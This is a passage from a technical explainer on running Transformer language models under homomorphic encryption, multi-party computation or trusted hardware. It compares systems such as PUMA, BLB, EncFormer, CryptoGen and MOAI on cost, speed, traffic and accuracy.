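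A system like Bel-0, by contrast, has almost no transfer cost to save, because a request and its answer add only about 1.4 MB of traffic. Belfort estimates that Bel-0 could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar if several users shared one B200, so a 100-token answer would cost about 3.6 cents.

A changed architecture would have to save computing time instead. If it doubled the speed, it would save about 1.8 cents per answer, and the provider would need 560,000 answers to recover $10,000. As compatible systems become cheaper to run, the savings per answer shrink and conversion becomes harder to justify.

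### Frequent releases and newer components

The more often a provider releases a new model, the fewer queries it can spread the cost of each conversion over. If a provider serves 1,000 secure queries a day and replaces its model every month, each conversion has to pay for itself within about 30,000 queries. That is more than enough in the MERGE example, but only about a twentieth of what the HE example needs, where even a year between releases would be too short. The provider could convert only some releases, but its secure customers would then be using an older model.

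The first conversion of a new design should cost the most, because engineers have to choose the substitutes and find training settings that work. If the next release keeps the same design, they can reuse that work and only need to retrain and test. If it adds new components, they can reuse less of it.

Switching from LayerNorm to RMSNorm is a fairly small change, because a method that uses a fixed denominator can be adapted with a new constant and retraining.

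Gated activations are harder to adapt. GPT-2's feed-forward block has one matrix before GELU, but Llama's has two, and the model multiplies their outputs together:

W_d(SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x)),

where ⊙ means multiplying matching numbers in two vectors. MERGE's method would have to merge the earlier matrices into both W_g and W_u. With GPT-2's dimensions, the merge would reduce the affected weights by 20% instead of 33%.

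PCFormer's linear bypass is also a poorer fit for gated blocks, because removing the activation still leaves the product of W_g x and W_u x. Doubling x quadruples this product, but multiplying x by a matrix gives an output that only doubles, so the bypass would have to learn an approximation.

A quadratic activation also becomes less stable inside a gate. If W_g x and W_u x both equal 100, an ordinary gated activation gives about 10,000, while MPCFormer's quadratic substitute for GELU gives about 128,000, which makes overflow more likely.

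Mixture-of-experts models replace a feed-forward block with many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and the model uses only the few with the highest scores, which saves work in plaintext. If the choice of experts must stay secret, a simple secure system has to run all of them. For a model that uses 4 of 64 experts per token, that means 16 times as much expert computation. Selecting the experts secretly could avoid some of this work, but it needs another protocol.

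Retraining a mixture-of-experts model is also harder. Suppose two experts have scores of 0.31 and 0.30, and the model uses only the higher-scoring one. An error of 0.02 can send the token to the wrong expert, whose weights may be quite different. The provider may therefore need to train the router to make the same choices as the original, as well as matching the original's hidden states. The MPCFormer and MERGE recipes do not cover this because BERT and GPT-2 have no router.

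Compatible systems also need work when a model introduces a new component. PUMA needed new polynomials for SiLU, but it can reuse them in other models with the same activation function. Under HE, some work remains even when the weights stay the same. To give Bel-0 a longer context, Belfort says it must split the prompt and stored attention data across several ciphertexts, adapt the attention code and retune the numerical precision.

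### Who serves a Transformer under encryption in 2026?

Bel-0 is the clearest public example, but it is a research preview, not yet a private service. All its users share one secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it. The preview is therefore suitable only for test data. Prompts are limited to 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together are limited to 513. Testers have run the system with their own keys, and Belfort plans a production version for 2027.

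Other companies have announced platforms or early deployments. SecurityBrief's *Niobium launches encrypted cloud platform for private AI* (2026) reports that Niobium opened its HE cloud, The Fog, as a private beta in April. *fhe-llm-demo* uses this platform. Cornami (2025) announced in a press release that it and DESILO had deployed a language model under HE, though a vendor's announcement is weaker evidence than a system outsiders can try.

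There is less evidence of services based on MPC. Li, Zhou and colleagues name Pyte and Hugging Face's Private Hub as platforms that show the potential of private Transformer inference. But Private Hub was a product for storing and sharing models within a company, not for computing on hidden inputs. No provider appears to have documented a public service that runs a large Transformer under MPC.

Bel-0 also leaves open how many customers would pay for secure inference. Llama's weights are public, so a hospital could keep its data private by running the same model on its own machine. imec says that having data that can't leave the building is a better reason to buy GPUs than saving money. Secure inference has a stronger advantage when the provider's weights are secret, because the customer can't download the model.

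Belfort's next model may be less compatible than its first. De Poorter describes Bel-1, due in 2027, as "designed for encrypted computing from the ground up". This suggests that Belfort expects a special design to be worth the effort, even though it already has a system that runs published weights. Belfort is unusual in that encrypted computing is its main business, so it may have no plaintext version to maintain. A company that already serves millions of plaintext users would have to keep a special encrypted model in step with its ordinary one.

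Belfort's figure of 2,800 tokens per dollar appears to be the only cost estimate a provider has published. It is for running an unchanged model after a planned improvement, so it doesn't show what a modified model would cost to build or maintain.

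## Can secure inference be fast without changing the model?

If the cryptography can run the original model quickly enough, a provider doesn't need a second version. PUMA, released in 2023, was an early attempt to run the original model quickly with MPC. Several later systems send less data or need no third server, but keeping the model unchanged still usually makes inference slower.

### How PUMA loads a published model

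PUMA takes a model written in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, and runs its code without edits. Dong and colleagues downloaded their models from Hugging Face. Loading has three steps:

1. The provider splits every weight into shares and sends them to the three servers, once per model.
2. SecretFlow-SPU, an open-source compiler for secure computation, breaks the model's code down into basic operations, each with its own MPC protocol.
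3. PUMA intercepts calls to GELU and softmax and substitutes faster versions. Otherwise the compiler would break these functions down too, for example by computing GELU through a slow general protocol for tanh.

The interception happens while the program runs, so the same mechanism works for other models that call GELU. Engineers may still need a JAX version of the model first, because most open models come with PyTorch code. They also have to choose a number format. Most of the tested models worked with 64-bit numbers, but T5-small and an image-captioning model used 128 bits.

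Kei and Chow's *SHAFT* takes a similar approach for PyTorch. The two-party system builds on CrypTen and imports Hugging Face models through ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. Like PUMA, it accepts ordinary token ids.

### PUMA's GELU and softmax

PUMA uses a different formula for GELU in each of four ranges. The coefficients here are rounded.

| Input x | PUMA's GELU |
|---|---|
| Below −4 | 0 |
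| −4 to −1.95 | −0.0110x³ − 0.1181x² − 0.4223x − 0.5054 |
| −1.95 to 3 | 0.0018x⁶ − 0.0377x⁴ + 0.3603x² + 0.5x + 0.0085 |
| Above 3 | x |

For an input of 2, this approximation gives 1.96, and the exact function gives 1.95. The largest error is about 0.014. Dong and colleagues first tried a single polynomial between −4 and 3, but its error was too high at every degree up to six.

The servers can't see x, so they can't choose a row of the table. They run three secure comparisons, compute both polynomials for every x, and multiply each result by a hidden bit that is 1 only when x is in that polynomial's range.

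For softmax, PUMA subtracts the largest score as usual, plus a tiny constant, so that every input to the exponential is negative. It then computes

exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/32)³² for x between −14 and 0,

and returns 0 for anything lower. The power takes five squarings. The cut-off loses almost nothing, since exp(−14) is smaller than the smallest fraction that PUMA's number format can hold.

The formula is less accurate for low scores. At −5 it gives 0.0044 instead of 0.0067, so a token five points below the best one gets about a third less weight than it should. This rarely matters because such a token has very little weight anyway.

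For BERT-base with 128 tokens, using one reciprocal per row of scores replaces about 2.4 million divisions with 18,432 reciprocals and 2.4 million multiplications.

Compared with SecretFlow-SPU's default methods, PUMA's softmax sends 76% less data and takes 66% less time on average. Its GELU saves only 20% of the data and 24% of the time.

PUMA still has to find the largest score in every row, which takes more rounds for longer texts. Kei and Chow avoid this by approaching softmax gradually. They start with equal weights for all tokens and adjust them in t small steps. In each step, a token's weight y changes by

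y·(x − a)/t,

where x is the token's score and a is the current weighted average of all the scores. For scores of 1 and −1, 16 steps give the first token a weight of 88.7%, compared with 88.1% for exact softmax. The method needs no exponential, division or maximum, but it can fail if the scores are too far apart, so SHAFT clips them first. The number of rounds no longer depends on the length of the text.

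### How close are PUMA's answers?

Dong and colleagues compared PUMA with plaintext inference on three language-understanding tasks for each of three BERT-family models. The nine pairs of scores differed by at most 0.011. The table includes the pair with the largest difference and some of the other results. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Measure | Plaintext | PUMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | QNLI accuracy | 0.916 | 0.916 |
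| RoBERTa-base | CoLA score | 0.629 | 0.618 |
| BERT-large | RTE accuracy | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| GPT-2 large | Perplexity | 10.142 | 10.161 |
| LLaMA-7B | Perplexity | 14.593 | 14.528 |

PUMA's slightly better perplexity on LLaMA-7B is probably chance, because that test used only 50 text samples.

PUMA matched plaintext less closely on speech. With Whisper-tiny, a small speech recogniser, its word error rate was about 0.05 higher than in plaintext, or roughly five more errors per 100 words. The model could generate up to 32 tokens in this test, so an early mistake could affect the words after it. The classification tests can't reveal this problem because they need only one answer. A provider should therefore test long outputs before assuming that a close approximation is accurate enough.

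### What does a LLaMA-7B token take?

The 2023 PUMA paper's title gives the time for LLaMA-7B as "five minutes", but the measured time was 200 seconds to generate one token from an 8-token prompt, with 1.8 GB of data sent. The three servers each had 128 processor threads and 1 TB of memory, and they communicated over a 20-gigabit link with a 0.1-millisecond round trip. BumbleBee, which needs only two servers, takes more than 13 minutes for the same task.

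PUMA needed another 164 seconds and 2.1 GB of traffic to generate a second token. Processing all nine tokens from the beginning would take about as much traffic, so the system apparently did not reuse its earlier work. At this rate, a 100-token answer would take at least four and a half hours.

### Is PUMA faster than MPCFormer?

The 2023 paper claims that PUMA is about twice as fast as MPCFormer, but it tested MPCFormer with its quadratics turned off. The comparison was therefore essentially with CrypTen computing the original functions. At the standard text lengths, PUMA's measured speedup ranged from 1.4 times on RoBERTa-base to 2.4 times on GPT-2 medium.

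The 2025 journal version corrects the comparison. It describes PUMA as about twice as fast as CrypTen, but reports that MPCFormer with its quadratic functions runs faster than PUMA and sends less data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to MPCFormer's less accurate functions.

For BERT-base with 128 tokens, PUMA was 1.6 times as fast as MPCFormer without quadratics. In MPCFormer's own tests, the quadratics made it 2.2 times as fast at that length, so the changed model would be about 1.35 times as fast as PUMA. At 512 tokens, where the quadratics give a 5.3-fold speedup, it could be nearly three times as fast as PUMA. These estimates are rough because they combine the two papers' tests, which used different hardware.

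The gap is probably wider on a slower network. PUMA takes 33 to 53% less time than CrypTen on a fast local network, but only about 17% less with a 400-megabit link and a 10-millisecond round trip. MPCFormer's quadratics remove much of the communication that slows both PUMA and CrypTen.

### The price of compatibility under HE

In MOAI, Zhang and colleagues compare a standard BERT-base more directly with Powerformer's retrained version. On an A100, the standard model took 284 seconds per input and Powerformer's took 152. Keeping the standard model therefore made inference about 1.9 times slower, although different encryption settings may account for part of the gap.

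Powerformer's own software took 345 seconds on the same type of chip to run the retrained model, which was designed for encryption. MOAI runs the original model in less time. A provider would therefore have gained more speed by waiting for better software than by retraining BERT for Powerformer, though combining the two is faster still.

MOAI averages 2.4 minutes per input on an H200, so a full batch of 256 should take about ten hours. All the inputs must come from the same user, because each user's data is encrypted with a different key. MOAI could suit a hospital with 256 documents to classify, but not a person waiting for one answer.

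Better hardware also helps. In 2023, PUMA ran LLaMA-7B on ordinary processors and took over 300 times as long per token as Bel-0 does on eight B200 chips.

### Sending less data between two parties

Many two-party systems use HE for matrix products and MPC for softmax and GELU. They need communication to convert the data each time they switch, and to remove the extra fractional bits that build up in multiplication. In BumbleBee, these two tasks account for more than 80% of the traffic.

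*Breaking the Layer Barrier* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BLB, a system that reduces the number of conversions. BLB divides each layer into smaller operations and groups neighbouring additions and multiplications under HE, even if they belong to different layers. For example, one group contains the last steps of LayerNorm, the next weight matrix and the first steps of GELU. Unlike MERGE, BLB keeps all of the model's operations and changes only how the two parties compute them.

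BLB uses published Hugging Face weights without fine-tuning. Its accuracy on four tasks stays within 0.4 percentage points of plaintext across BERT-base, BERT-large and GPT-2. However, it is written in C++, so a new architecture may require new code.

The longer groups need larger ciphertexts and more computation. On a processor with a 1-gigabit link, BLB took 6.1 minutes for BERT-base with 128 tokens, while BumbleBee took 5.0. With an A100 to speed up the HE part, BLB took 2.5 minutes and BumbleBee 4.3. BLB sent 3.0 GB in both cases, about half as much as BumbleBee. On a 100-megabit link with an 80-millisecond round trip, BLB took 13.2 minutes even with the A100.

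*EncFormer* reduces the conversions further by putting data in both the real and imaginary parts of complex numbers. Earlier systems used only the real part when converting, so EncFormer needs half as many ciphertexts. It also arranges the output of each HE step in the order the next step needs, which avoids rearranging encrypted data.

On an A100, EncFormer runs BERT-base in 2.1 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. On the slow link, it takes 8.9 minutes and BLB takes 13.2. These totals combine measured computing time with a calculated network delay. The figures for rival systems come from their own papers.

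EncFormer also needs fine-tuning and distillation for each task. Its accuracy is 0.7 points lower than a standard BERT's on film reviews and 2.5 points lower on the small RTE test. Most of the reported speedup over BLB seems to come from the new data layout and conversions, since removing either loses much of the gain. A provider might therefore be able to use these improvements with an unchanged model, but the paper does not test this.

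Even EncFormer is still about 30,000 times slower than plaintext, where BERT-base takes 4.5 milliseconds on the same chip.

### Reusing earlier work during text generation

*Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoGen, a two-party system that combines homomorphic encryption (HE) and multi-party computation (MPC). Ordinary serving software stores keys and values to avoid reprocessing earlier tokens, and CryptoGen does the same with encrypted keys and values.

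Two features make this practical:

- **Data layout.** When CryptoGen reads the prompt, it packs numbers from many tokens into each ciphertext. During generation there is only one new token, so it packs that token's numbers together instead. It then adds the new key and value to the free space in existing ciphertexts.
- **Noise removal.** Stored ciphertexts gradually become too noisy to decrypt. When one approaches the limit, the server adds a random mask and sends it to the user's device, which decrypts it and encrypts it again. The server then removes the mask. This takes less than 1% of the running time.

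Zhang and colleagues tested CryptoGen with GPT-2 base on a workstation with a 16-core processor. The table compares CryptoGen with a version of Bolt adapted to generate text by reprocessing the whole sequence for each token.

| Text length | Bolt, one block | CryptoGen, one block | CryptoGen, all 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 11.9 s | 9.6 s | 1.9 minutes |
| 128 tokens | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 3.3 minutes |
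| 256 tokens | 81.1 s | 33.8 s | 6.8 minutes |
| 512 tokens | 225.7 s | 65.6 s | 13.1 minutes |

The last column is the time for one block multiplied by twelve. CryptoGen advertises a speedup of 4.4 to 7.6 times for 128 to 512 tokens, but the speedup in these block timings is only 1.7 to 3.4 times. The growth in time with length is more informative. From 256 to 512 tokens, CryptoGen's time roughly doubles, while Bolt's nearly triples.

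Under CryptoGen, GPT-2's perplexity rises from 30.63 to 30.66 on WikiText-2, a set of encyclopedia articles, and from 53.65 to 54.64 on news text. These small changes suggest that CryptoGen can use a trained GPT-2 without retraining. Like MERGE, CryptoGen avoids reprocessing earlier tokens, but it keeps attention that depends on the words.

### Moving the work before the query or to the user

Some systems answer quickly because they do much of the work in advance. In SIGMA, a trusted dealer gives both parties large keys that let them compute comparisons and table lookups with little communication. Each query needs new keys, and for BERT-base with 128 tokens, each party receives 16.7 GB of them.

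SIGMA's published times exclude the time needed to deliver these keys. Xu and colleagues included it when they ran SIGMA on a 1-gigabit link, and BERT-base took 7.8 minutes. Sending both sets of keys over such a link takes about four and a half minutes. A provider could deliver them overnight, but each party would need to store 16.7 GB for every query it expected. SHAFT reportedly matches SIGMA's running time with 25 to 41% less communication.

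*Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) moves work to the user. The provider encrypts its weights and sends them to the user once. For each query, the user multiplies its share of the data by the encrypted weights and returns the masked result, which the provider decrypts. The user no longer has to encrypt and send its share for every matrix product.

Nimbus also fits its approximations of GELU and softmax to the inputs these functions usually receive in a model, so it can use simpler polynomials. Li and colleagues report that Nimbus runs BERT-base at least 2.7 times as fast as BumbleBee does, with 60% less communication and an average accuracy loss of 0.08%.

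Nimbus is designed for users whose machines are similar to the provider's, with perhaps 64 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. A hospital could supply such a machine, but a phone would not be powerful enough. Nimbus avoids converting the model, but it makes releases harder to distribute because the provider would have to send new encrypted weights to every user after each model update.

### Why the fastest figure may not be the best

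The next table compares four systems on BERT-base with 128 tokens.

| System | Who computes | Hardware and network | Time | Traffic | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three servers | 32 virtual processors each, 5 Gbit/s | 34 seconds | 10.8 GB | No |
| BLB | User and provider | A100, 1 Gbit/s | 2.5 minutes | 3.0 GB | No |
| EncFormer | User and provider | A100, 1 Gbit/s (calculated) | 2.1 minutes | 2.2 GB | Yes |
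| MOAI | Provider only | H200 | 2.4 minutes on average, in batches of 256 | Encrypted input and output | No |

PUMA has the shortest time but requires the most trust, because two colluding servers could read both the prompt and the weights. BLB and EncFormer don't depend on a third party. With MOAI, the user can disconnect after sending the encrypted input.

PUMA was also tested on the fastest network. On a 100-megabit link, sending its 10.8 GB would take nearly five minutes if each server sent a third. BLB takes 6.6 minutes at that speed, so PUMA's large lead would mostly disappear.

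The systems don't count traffic in the same way either. EncFormer's 2.2 GB excludes conversions between HE and MPC, which add about 10%.

BLB's apparent advantage over MPCFormer is probably an advantage over CrypTen running the original functions. In the BLB paper, Xu and colleagues list MPCFormer's traffic as 12.1 GB for BERT-base and 32.6 GB for BERT-large. Dong and colleagues measured the same amounts in the 2023 PUMA paper with MPCFormer's quadratic approximations turned off.

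### Trusted hardware

A provider can also run the unmodified model inside a protected area of a chip. The processor encrypts the data in memory and blocks the machine's owner from reading it. Before sending a prompt, the user's device checks a signed statement from the chip that identifies the software it is running, a process called remote attestation. Inside the protected area, the chip works on ordinary numbers, so the model needs no polynomials or retraining. The slowdown is typically a few percent, mostly from encrypting data as it moves between chips.

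Apple and Google already offer services of this kind. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI models on servers with its own chips, and publishes the server software for researchers to inspect. Google announced Private AI Compute, a similar service for its Gemini models, in 2025.

Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the software inside the protected area and the physical security of the data centre. In 2025, researchers extracted secrets from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors by attaching a device to the memory. HE would still protect the prompt from someone with physical access to the server, because the server never holds the decryption key.
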